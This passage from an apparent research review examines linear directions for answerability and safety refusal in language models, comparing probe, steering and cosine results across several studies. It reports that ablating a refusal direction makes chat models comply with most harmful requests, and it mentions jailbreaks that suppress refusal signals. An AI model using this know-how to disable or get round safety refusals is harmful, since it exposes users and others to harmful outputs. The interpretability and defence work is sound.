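Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether models that answer an unanswerable question still represent internally that it is unanswerable. They tested three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on the reading datasets SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that are flagged. A perfect score is 100.

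With an ordinary prompt, the models answered almost every question, and treating their refusals as predictions that a question was unanswerable gave an F1 of only 6 to 46. A logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state at the first generated token, trained on just 800 examples, scored 76 to 90. For Flan-T5 on Natural Questions, the replies scored 5.7 and the probe scored 86.1. The same kind of probe on the input layer, before the model had processed any context, scored at most 48. The final-layer states therefore contained information about answerability even when the model went on to answer.

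Stating in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable is simpler than using a probe and worked about as well on some datasets. When Slobodkin and colleagues did this, the F1 of Flan-T5's replies on SQuAD rose from 37 to 92, slightly above the F1 of its probe.

They also tested whether the model uses this information. In Flan-UL2, they removed from the first token's hidden state all the information a linear classifier could use to predict answerability. The F1 of the model's replies on SQuAD fell from 50 to 31, so some of what they removed affected the decision to abstain. The edit also lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 87% to 82%, so its effects were not limited to unanswerable ones.

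### Choosing a direction by its power to cause abstention

Slobodkin and colleagues looked for the direction that best predicts the label. Lavi, Milo and Geva instead chose the direction that most strongly makes the model decline to answer (*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, 2026, first released in 2025). They tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on the three datasets above and RepLiQA, and told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

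The first step was to compute a candidate direction, v, for each layer and token position by subtracting the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones. The tokens used are the formatting tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's text and the model's reply. At these positions, the model has read the whole passage and question but has not started to answer.

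The second step chooses one candidate. Both models split "unanswerable" into several tokens, the first of which is "un". For each candidate, Lavi and colleagues took a separate set of questions, added the candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position, and read off p_un, the probability that the reply would begin with "un". The candidate's steering score is the average log-odds:

ψ(v) = mean of ln[p_un / (1 − p_un)]

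A candidate scores ln 9, or about 2.2, if it brings p_un to 0.9 on every question, and −2.2 if it leaves p_un at 0.1. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the answerability direction. In Llama, it came from layer 16 of 32 and the last position for all four datasets. In Gemma, it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

The classifier projects a new question's hidden state onto the chosen direction and labels the question unanswerable if the projection exceeds a threshold set on validation data.

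### How well the direction detects unanswerable questions

Lavi and colleagues compared this method with a logistic-regression classifier like the one from 2023. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the answerable and unanswerable classes. The columns headed "other three" show the mean score on the datasets not used to learn the direction or the classifier. For the last column, they kept the direction and reset only the threshold, using labelled questions from each new dataset.

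| Model | Learned from | Classifier, same dataset | Direction, same dataset | Classifier, other three | Direction, other three | Direction, other three, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SQuAD 2.0 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 67.5 | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| Llama | RepLiQA | 98.1 | 96.4 | 69.6 | 69.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 81.4 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| Llama | MuSiQue | 83.0 | 77.1 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 83.4 |
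| Gemma | SQuAD 2.0 | 85.9 | 84.2 | 72.1 | 72.5 | 83.0 |
| Gemma | RepLiQA | 98.0 | 89.0 | 65.1 | 68.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma | Natural Questions | 83.2 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 78.8 |
| Gemma | MuSiQue | 83.8 | 75.9 | 56.9 | 74.6 | 78.9 |

On the dataset it was trained on, the classifier always scores higher than the direction, by 1 to 9 points. On new datasets, the direction scores higher on average, but by only 3 or 4 points with the original threshold. Most of its advantage comes from changing the threshold.

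The full results in the preprint show why the threshold matters. When Lavi and colleagues applied Llama's SQuAD direction to MuSiQue, it flagged 98% of the unanswerable questions but also 84% of the answerable ones. With a new threshold, it flagged 77% and 23%, respectively. The direction still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones, but all of MuSiQue's scores had shifted upwards. Lavi and colleagues could have made the comparison fairer by refitting the classifier's offset in the same way. Because they didn't, some of the classifier's losses on new datasets may also come from the threshold.

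For Gemma, reading the model's replies is a strong alternative to using the direction. With the instruction to say "unanswerable", Gemma's replies scored 80.8 on Natural Questions and 79.2 on MuSiQue, against 80.6 and 75.9 for the direction. Llama's replies scored lower than its direction on all four datasets.

Some of the apparent errors are faults in the data. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions by hand and attributed 53 of the errors to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. One question, about where in the body the ileum is, was labeled "unanswerable" although the passage described the ileum as part of the small intestine.

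The way the datasets are built may also help a classifier. In Natural Questions, each unanswerable question is paired with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen for its similarity to the question. That paragraph may still be less related to the question than the original one, so a direction could reflect the weaker match rather than whether the answer is present.

### What steering does to abstention

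Lavi and colleagues then added multiples of the chosen direction, from −2 to 2, to the hidden state and had another language model judge whether each reply was an abstention. The abstention rates are averages over both models and all four datasets.

| Multiple of the direction | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

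(Their formula scales the direction to length 1 first. A push of 2 units could hardly affect Gemma, though, since its hidden states in the middle layers are tens of thousands of units long. The multiples probably refer to the original difference in means.)

Steering does cause abstention, and steering in the opposite direction largely prevents it. A comparison with random vectors of the same size would have strengthened this evidence, but general disturbance would not explain why the effect reverses with the direction of steering. At full strength, however, steering made the model decline nearly every question, whether or not the passage answered it, so it overrode the model's judgement of the passage rather than improving it.

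Steering can be more selective. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered a few sparse autoencoder features in Qwen3.5-2B, and steered more strongly when features linked to abstention were already active. On maths problems, correct abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. The same features did not help on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that different sources of unanswerability need different control signals.

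### Do the classifiers carry over to other kinds of question?

Lavi and colleagues ran their main tests on four datasets that all involve missing evidence. They also applied the same directions to SelfAware, whose questions include matters of opinion and matters without scientific consensus, and to CREPE, which contains questions with false premises. With new thresholds, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware but only 59 to 62 on CREPE. A direction for missing evidence therefore detects false premises poorly, which is consistent with the modest cosines between the two kinds of direction.

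Heindrich and colleagues found that linear probes and sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 transferred unevenly. They trained the probes on 2,000 SQuAD questions, then searched about 131,000 existing autoencoder features for those that best separated the answerable questions in that set from the unanswerable ones. On new SQuAD questions, the probes were about 90% accurate and the best single feature about 80%.

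On other datasets, neither method was reliably better. At layer 31, both did well on the equations with missing variables. A few features matched the probe on another set of reading questions and did fairly well on the actor dataset, where the probe did badly. All the top features did poorly on yes-or-no questions. When Heindrich and colleagues retrained the probe on different random samples from SQuAD, the resulting directions were very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied a lot.

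A separate search on each dataset always found a feature with an accuracy above 80%, but often not one that the SQuAD search had ranked highly. This suggests that the model has several signals for different reasons a question may lack an answer, and that a search on one dataset finds the signal for that dataset's reason. The probe's failure on the actors is also less surprising given that those labels are about familiar names, while the SQuAD labels are about the contents of a passage.

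Models trained to judge answerability still have this problem. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports that their judgements pick up features of the training domain and get worse on other domains.

### How the selection rule can build in overlap with refusal

Lavi and colleagues' method uses the model's behaviour to choose the direction. For a small push, the steering score is approximately

ψ(v) ≈ ψ(0) + g·v = ψ(0) + ‖g‖ ‖v‖ cos(g, v)

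where g is the gradient of the score, the direction in which a small push raises the log-odds of "un" fastest. Suppose the candidates at two layers separate the questions equally well. The rule will choose the one that is longer or that points more towards saying "unanswerable". The result is partly a direction for declining. If any of the machinery for declining also serves safety refusals, the rule favours candidates that engage it, and some overlap with a safety-refusal direction is then built in.

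The rule chooses among candidates without changing them, so the size of this effect is unclear. Measuring the cosine between every candidate and a safety-refusal direction would show whether the chosen one overlaps with it more than the rest do.

Declining also influences the difference in means through the data, before any selection. With Lavi and colleagues' prompt, Llama declined 42 to 89% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the dataset. The difference in means therefore contrasts states in which the model is often about to decline with states in which it usually is not. Researchers could remove this influence by computing the means only from questions that the model went on to answer.

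However, the direction does more than predict whether the model will decline to answer. On RepLiQA, it flagged 96% of the unanswerable questions, while Llama declined 42%. So for at least 54% of the unanswerable questions, the direction flagged the question and Llama answered anyway.

Du and Hu paired valid maths and code problems with impossible ones, then built one direction from the labels alone and another from the model's behaviour. The label-only direction is the difference in means between valid and impossible prompts, after removing the 100 axes along which valid prompts vary most. It separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 models. The behaviour direction uses only impossible prompts, and contrasts those where the model flagged the impossibility with those where it answered anyway. The two directions had an average cosine of 0.40, so recognising that a problem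 is impossible and acting on it are related but distinct.

The label-only direction also affects behaviour. In Mistral-7B, steering with it changed whether the model treated a problem as invalid 33 to 44 percentage points more often than random steering did. This held both ways and for both maths and code. But it almost never produced phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know". On missing-evidence questions from SQuAD, adding the direction had a weaker effect of 4 to 24 points across four models. Lavi and colleagues' direction, which they chose for its effect on a refusal word, produced abstention on nearly every SQuAD question. The two studies also differ in models, prompts and definitions of abstention, so the contrast can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

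After Du and Hu removed the 100 axes, both of their directions were nearly perpendicular to the safety-refusal direction, with average cosines below 0.1. When they left those axes in, the cosine between the safety-refusal direction and the direction built from question labels alone averaged 0.24 and reached 0.78 in one case. The two directions may overlap because both pick up broad differences in topic and format between prompts.

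## What is the safety-refusal direction?

The cosine similarities Du and Hu measured with the safety-refusal direction varied a lot depending on how they built the other direction. The similarities also depend on what the safety-refusal direction captures. Researchers first treated it as a single direction that governs all refusals of harmful requests, but later work has split it into several parts.

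### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference in means to harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models. In each model they found a direction that made the model refuse harmless instructions when added and comply with most harmful ones when removed. This direction became the usual starting point for research on safety refusals.

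Removing the direction had little effect on most benchmarks, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points across seven models. TruthfulQA is about facts rather than harm, so the direction may overlap with something that makes a model careful about facts. Alternatively, the difference in means may include components unrelated to refusal.

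Their other results favour the second explanation, at least in part. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that controls refusal while changing replies to harmless prompts as little as possible. Removing that direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points, on average about 40% less than removing the original direction did. So a good part of the original loss came from components of the original direction that aren't needed to control refusal. The cause of the remaining loss is unclear.

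The side effects of removing the refusal direction also differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested how well models could judge right and wrong after the removal. Accuracy fell from 75% to 60% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 75% to 73% in OLMo-3-7B. Removing random directions from the Llama model left its accuracy at about 75%.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

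When a model refuses a harmful prompt, the request is harmful and the model is about to decline, so we can't tell from a difference in means which of the two it captures. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by reading the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the formatting tokens that the chat system adds after the instruction.

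Zhao and colleagues located two groups of hidden states, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which group was closer to the hidden states for harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless instructions that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful instructions lay closer to the harmful group, and the refused harmless instructions lay closer to the harmless group. At the end of the prompt, the reverse was true. Hidden states therefore group by harmfulness at the earlier token and by whether the model will refuse at the later one.

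That pattern may not hold at every layer or in every model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a refusal direction from layer 11 that cleanly separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. But harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused fell among the answered ones, so the direction tracked harm better than refusal.

Subtracting the group averages at each token gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report that the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't be used to distinguish them.

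Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a *reply inversion* test, in which the model should signal harm with a word that doesn't sound like a refusal. After the user's instruction, they ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If a push makes the model represent a harmless request as harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly". If the push only promotes refusal words, the answer should stay "No". The table shows their two examples.

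| Request | Answer without steering | After a push along the harmfulness direction | After a push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (pushed towards harmful) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (pushed towards harmless) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's assessment both ways, while the refusal direction led to "No" regardless of the request. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that a model that answers "No" to this question has still answered it, so the refusal direction did not make the model decline. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction may act on the words of refusal rather than on a decision to decline. Similarly, in Kazei's steering results for questions the model couldn't answer, most of the replies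 that opened like refusals went on to give an answer.

The test has held up only partly in other models. Reblitz-Richardson reports that steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% in a first experiment but none in a second, which matched the size of the pushes and compared them with random directions.

The trigger for refusal also seems to vary between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden state between matched pairs of requests to see which parts carried the difference in refusal. In OLMo-3-7B, swapping the harm direction alone transferred 33% of the full effect and swapping 16 directions for moral content transferred 24%, so neither swap accounted for most of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm direction transferred 59% and the moral directions 85%. The OLMo figures come from only 42 pairs.

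### The same prompts can give different cosines

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token at which they read the hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions peaked around layer 12 of 32 and dropped through the later layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most layers.

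Reblitz-Richardson found an even larger range within one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The cosine between the harm and refusal directions was 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later position than the harm direction. It was 0.977 when both came from the end of the instruction and from overlapping sets of prompts, a result that Reblitz-Richardson calls "close to tautological". An uncertainty direction could be nearly perpendicular to one of these refusal directions and have a large cosine with the other.

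The distinction can also help defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. Using the harmfulness signal in Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. HARC instead trains a model so that harmful prompts activate both signals together.

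### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found whole regions of directions that control refusal, rather than only one. They searched for these directions instead of averaging hidden states. They counted a direction as controlling refusal if pushing hidden states further along it made refusal more likely, and if removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing normal replies to harmless ones.

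They describe each region as a *cone*. Take N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, each of length 1. The cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. The direction halfway between them, (b₁ + b₂)/√2, belongs to the cone. The direction b₁ − b₂ does not, because it would promote refusal along one axis and suppress it along the other. In a *refusal cone*, every direction is supposed to control refusal, including the ones in the middle.

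Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, the weakest sampled directions became less effective, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models. The number of dimensions counted therefore depends on how effective the weakest directions are required to be.

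A cone makes a single cosine less informative. Suppose a direction for not knowing has a cosine of 0.2 with each of five perpendicular refusal directions. Its cosine with the direction in the middle of the cone is

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/√5 ≈ 0.45

so the overlap looks more than twice as large, although every one of these directions controls refusal. The direction for not knowing could also have a cosine of 0.45 with one edge of the cone and zero with the other four. A researcher who compares it with only one refusal direction could get very different answers.

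Other work separates refusals by the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tests whether such differences affect behaviour in Gemma-2-9B. The second paper compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal things about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions. Removing the sparse autoencoder features most aligned with one kind selectively reduced refusals of that kind.

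### Why perpendicular directions can interact

Perpendicular directions can interact even without a threshold if a later layer reads one and writes along the other. Suppose a hidden state has a component of 10 along v and 4 along r, and a later layer adds half of the v component along r. The component along r becomes 9, but it stays at 4 if we remove the v component beforehand.

Wollschläger and colleagues observed such an interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, and then removed each of the two in turn. Each removal weakened the other direction in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard called *representational independence*. Two directions a and b meet it if, at every layer ℓ under study,

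cos(h(ℓ), a) = cos(h(ℓ) with b removed, a)

cos(h(ℓ), b) = cos(h(ℓ) with a removed, b)

Here "with b removed" means that the researchers ablate b at every layer in a separate run, so that any effect on later layers can appear. Real directions meet the standard only approximately, so the search penalises differences between the two sides.

Several refusal directions in the same model came close to meeting it. Each affected refusal clearly more than random directions did, though each further direction found had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once had a larger effect, but combining differences in means from several layers did not increase the effect. This supports the view that the independent directions act through partly separate mechanisms. However, the optimiser used the same target replies for every direction, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge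 may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

Researchers could apply the same standard to a direction for not knowing and a safety-refusal direction by removing one and measuring how strongly later layers still express the other. The cosine similarity between the two directions at a single layer does not measure this effect.

### Models that reason before they answer

A chat model without a reasoning stage has to decide whether to refuse or comply by the time it starts its reply, while a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought and could decide at any point in it. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied when this decision happens in four open-weight models. For each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, they sampled five chains of thought, then five final replies for each chain. An automatic grader scored every reply from 0 for a refusal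 to 1 for full compliance.

If a prompt has two chains of thought, and one always leads to a score of 0 and the other always to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across all replies but zero within each chain. The choice of chain then explains the whole outcome. In all four models, scores varied less within a chain than across all replies to the same prompt. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was just 0.003, so the written reasoning almost completely fixed the outcome. (That model also refused most of the prompts anyway, which left little variation to explain.)

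To find where the outcome became fixed, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts per model for which the chain of thought mattered most. They cut each chain off after successive sentences and had the model continue it ten times from each cut. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's outputs, often settled the outcome in its first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, settled the outcome more gradually. The difference in training may explain this, but the models also differ in size, and the prompts were deliberately unusual.

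Reblitz-Richardson's results also suggest that GPT-OSS-20B's decision about whether to refuse can still change during its reasoning. When the reasoning began with text arguing that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests in the test.

A single direction captures refusal less cleanly in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. Both influenced refusal, but less reliably than in models without a reasoning stage. Removing them also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that searching replies for phrases like "I am sorry" is a less reliable way to detect refusal in reasoning models.

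The refusal signal can also change late in the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks a probe's refusal score through the chain of thought. In reasoning models that do badly on safety tests, the score drops sharply over the last few tokens before the reply. Phi and Qwen3's reasoning models, which do better on those tests, show little or no drop.

A comparison at the last token of the prompt may therefore be too early to capture either kind of signal. Correctness probes at that token in GPT-OSS-20B also became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer.

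### Reading a cosine with this direction

A direction from harmful and harmless prompts can contain harm, declining, topic and phrasing in unknown proportions. Suppose that harm, not knowing and declining each have their own direction, that all three are perpendicular, and that

refusal direction = 0.8·harm + 0.6·declining

uncertainty direction = 0.8·not knowing + 0.6·declining

The cosine between the two directions is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even though harm and not knowing have nothing in common. If researchers built the uncertainty direction only from questions that the model tried to answer, the declining part could disappear and the cosine would drop to zero. But a difference in topic or style shared by both sets of prompts could also produce a cosine of 0.36.

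Differences in phrasing are a particular risk at the end of the instruction, because the hidden state there depends strongly on the token itself. If most harmless prompts end in a question mark and most harmful ones don't, the "harmfulness" direction will partly encode punctuation. Chua and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so the two sets may differ in similar ways.

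Some evidence suggests that the refusal direction at the end of the prompt does not mainly reflect topic and phrasing. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same contrast to OLMo-3 before and after its training as an assistant. The earlier model processes the same topics and wording but has not yet learned to refuse as an assistant. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, so most of the final direction was new. Training also rotates other directions, but those for moral content kept a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with their earlier versions.

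A different problem at the end of the prompt is that hidden states there vary along few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models whose hidden states have thousands. Among random directions with the same spread as the hidden states, 5% of cosines exceeded 0.41 in OLMo, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama. A cosine of 0.4 between an uncertainty direction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt is therefore weak evidence of a shared signal.

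Matched prompts, like the pairs that Itai and colleagues built, control for differences in topic and phrasing. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. The prompts in each set share a template, such as a request for someone's phone number. The target is fictional in one prompt and real and sensitive in another. Each of these two prompts has a control that replaces the target with one the model can safely answer about.

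However, matching does not separate harm from declining. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six of their models refused both problem prompts and answered both controls, so the models declined every harmful and every unanswerable prompt in the data. To separate a prompt's harmfulness or unanswerability from the model's declining, researchers need harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, as Zhao and colleagues used. They also need questions that the model tries to answer without knowing the answer.

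## How close do the directions for not knowing and for refusing harm lie?

Five papers from 2026 compare directions for different reasons to decline, with cosines from almost zero to almost 0.8. Aaliyan (2026), in *Two Refusals or One?*, reports the lowest headline figure and, as Lim and colleagues summarise it, concludes that not knowing and refusing harm do not share a dominant direction. Son and colleagues report the highest and conclude that the two share a large common component. Itai and colleagues and Lim and colleagues fall in between. Joad and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compare eleven kinds of refusal, but none is simply not knowing a fact.

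| Study | Models | Prompts without harm | Harmful prompts | Layer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | — | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | Harmful requests | — | 0.049 (mean) |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Questions about invented names, each paired with a real one | Harmful instructions, each paired with a harmless one | Where steering works best (19 and 17 of 36) | 0.19 |
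| Lim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B | Missing evidence, unsolvable maths and false premises, combined | Harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets | Where steering works best (13, 18 and 23) | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Joad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Four kinds, such as incomplete requests | Seven kinds, such as hate speech | 20 | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 between kinds |
| Son and colleagues | Six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | Invented targets, on sensitive topics | Real targets, on the same topics | Where the cosine is highest | 0.70 to 0.79 |

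The cosines range from 0.049, an angle of 87 degrees, to 0.79, an angle of 38 degrees. Differences between models explain only part of this range, because two studies got different results for the same model. Lim and colleagues and Son and colleagues both tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B. For Gemma, Lim and colleagues found 0.68 and Son and colleagues found 0.72. For Qwen, Son and colleagues found 0.78, while Lim and colleagues' figure is below 0.68, because their Gemma result was their highest.

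*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.03 between the gradients for epistemic abstention and safety refusal in Qwen3-4B, the model for which Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.19 between hidden-state directions. The two results are compatible because gradients describe how training would change the model's weights, and two gradients can be perpendicular when the corresponding directions in the hidden states are not.

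### Correctness and semantic entropy are missing

None of the comparisons by Itai, Lim, Joad or Son and their colleagues includes a correctness direction or a semantic-entropy direction. They all start from prompts the model should decline, whereas uncertainty probes are trained on ordinary questions, so they don't show how close an uncertainty probe's direction lies to the safety-refusal direction.

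We also can't infer how close two directions lie from their cosines with a third. Suppose a direction for "about to be wrong" and the safety-refusal direction each have a cosine of 0.5 with an abstention direction. Each is then 60 degrees from the abstention direction, so the angle between them could be anything from 0 to 120 degrees, and their cosine anything from 1 to −0.5.

### Son and colleagues' matched prompts

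Each of Son and colleagues' 213 matched sets follows the pattern of this example, in which all four prompts ask for a phone number.

| | Prompt the model should refuse | Control it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Zane Carter, a character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 600 pairs of problem prompts across 20 topics. They kept 213 complete sets after filtering for quality, usable controls and the models' actual behaviour.

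The six models are Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a further-trained version of each. Ordinary chat models learn the two kinds of refusal at different stages and from different data, which could itself make the directions differ. Son and colleagues therefore trained the extra versions to decline questions they can't answer and then to refuse unsafe requests, using the same procedure for all three.

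For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the control's last-token hidden state from the refused prompt's and averaged the differences over the 213 sets. The cosine similarity between the two averages peaked a quarter to halfway through the network and stayed high in later layers. They also trained a probe to separate refused prompts from controls for one kind of refusal and tested it on the other. The last four columns of the table show accuracy at the peak layer.

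| Model | Peak cosine | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.794 | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama, further trained | 0.745 | 0.960 | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen | 0.789 | 0.962 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen, further trained | 0.750 | 0.962 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma | 0.711 | 0.962 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
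| Gemma, further trained | 0.699 | 0.956 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

The further training slightly lowered the cosine in all three families. For Qwen3.5-9B, the cosine was 0.781 on the original matched sets and 0.756 on a second collection of 125 sets, which the researchers derived from the XSTest benchmark. The high cosine is therefore not specific to one collection of prompts.

It is less certain whether the cosine exceeds chance, because the permutation test that Son and colleagues describe can't establish this. The test swaps the labels "knowledge" and "safety" at random within each set and recomputes the cosine. Each average then contains a mixture of both kinds of difference, so the two averages become more alike, and the scrambled cosines should be higher than the real one. A better test would flip the sign of each difference between a refused prompt and its control, as Luo and colleagues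 did for a different direction in Qwen3-14B.

### What the "common" share adds

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part common to both and a part specific to one kind of refusal. The common direction lies halfway between the two. They report that each direction's projection onto this common direction is 0.92 to 0.95, and conclude that the dominant part of each is shared.

This number is the cosine in another form. If the angle between the two directions is θ and their cosine is c, each lies at an angle of θ/2 from the halfway direction, so

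common share = cos(θ/2) = √((1 + c)/2)

A cosine of 0.699 gives a common share of 0.92, and a cosine of 0.794 gives 0.95. Two perpendicular directions would still score √(1/2), or 0.71. Itai and colleagues' cosine of 0.19 would give 0.77, which sounds like substantial overlap but is only slightly higher than the score for perpendicular directions.

Son and colleagues offer a probe check as independent support, but it has a similar problem. They trained one probe to separate all refused prompts from all controls, and its AUC (another name for AUROC) was about 0.45 higher than that of a probe with shuffled labels. A single probe can do this even if the two refusal directions are perpendicular, because it can use their sum as its weights, so that moving along either direction raises the score.

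Their other probe, trained to tell knowledge refusals from safety refusals directly, is better evidence. It scored only about 0.11 above its shuffled baseline, but the task should have been easy if the two kinds of prompt moved the hidden state in unrelated directions. So the models represent these particular knowledge and safety prompts in much the same way, at least at the last token.

### Could the threshold produce the asymmetry?

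Safety probes were right about 80 to 86% of the time on knowledge prompts, while knowledge probes were right 58 to 63% of the time on safety prompts. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusal relies more on a signal the two share, and that knowledge refusal has more signal specific to it.

The cosine is symmetric, so the difference has to come from the probes or the prompts. Part of it comes from the prompts, since refused knowledge prompts are easier to separate from their controls. In Llama, the safety probe was more accurate on knowledge prompts (0.847) than on safety prompts (0.818). But the difficulty of the safety prompts doesn't explain the whole gap, because safety probes reached at least 0.816 on them and knowledge probes at most 0.631.

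The threshold could explain the rest, because Son and colleagues measured accuracy with the threshold that each probe had learned on the other kind of prompt. Suppose a knowledge probe flags every score above 0, and its scores on the safety prompts average 3 for refused prompts and 1 for controls, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The probe would flag 99.9% of the refused prompts but also 84% of the controls, for an accuracy of 58%. Its AUROC would still be 0.92, and moving the threshold to 2 would raise its accuracy to 84%, about as good as a safety probe's.

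Lavi and colleagues saw this with answerability. A direction from one dataset flagged nearly everything in another until they reset the threshold. Son and colleagues found the same asymmetry across layers, in two newer models, with the XSTest prompts, and after reversing the order of the further training, but they did not reset the threshold in any of these checks. AUROCs for the transferred probes would show how much of the asymmetry remains, because they don't depend on a threshold.

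If some does remain, it has a simpler explanation than the one Son and colleagues prefer. A knowledge probe can succeed by detecting whether the model recognises a name, because the refused prompts contain invented names and the controls contain famous ones. A safety probe can't use this shortcut, because name recognition doesn't help distinguish Sarah Johnson from the management office, so it may have to use something more general.

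### Specialisation in the last layers

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify". On this account, the model first commits to refusing through a shared signal, and later layers specify whether the reason is ignorance or harm.

Their main evidence comes from projecting the differences from every layer onto the part of the final-layer knowledge direction that is perpendicular to the common direction. The projections of the knowledge and safety differences both stay close to zero through most of the network. In the last layers, the knowledge projection becomes positive and the safety projection becomes negative.

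The opposite signs at the final layer follow from the construction. If k and s are the two refusal directions, each of length 1, then

k − (k + s)/2 = (k − s)/2

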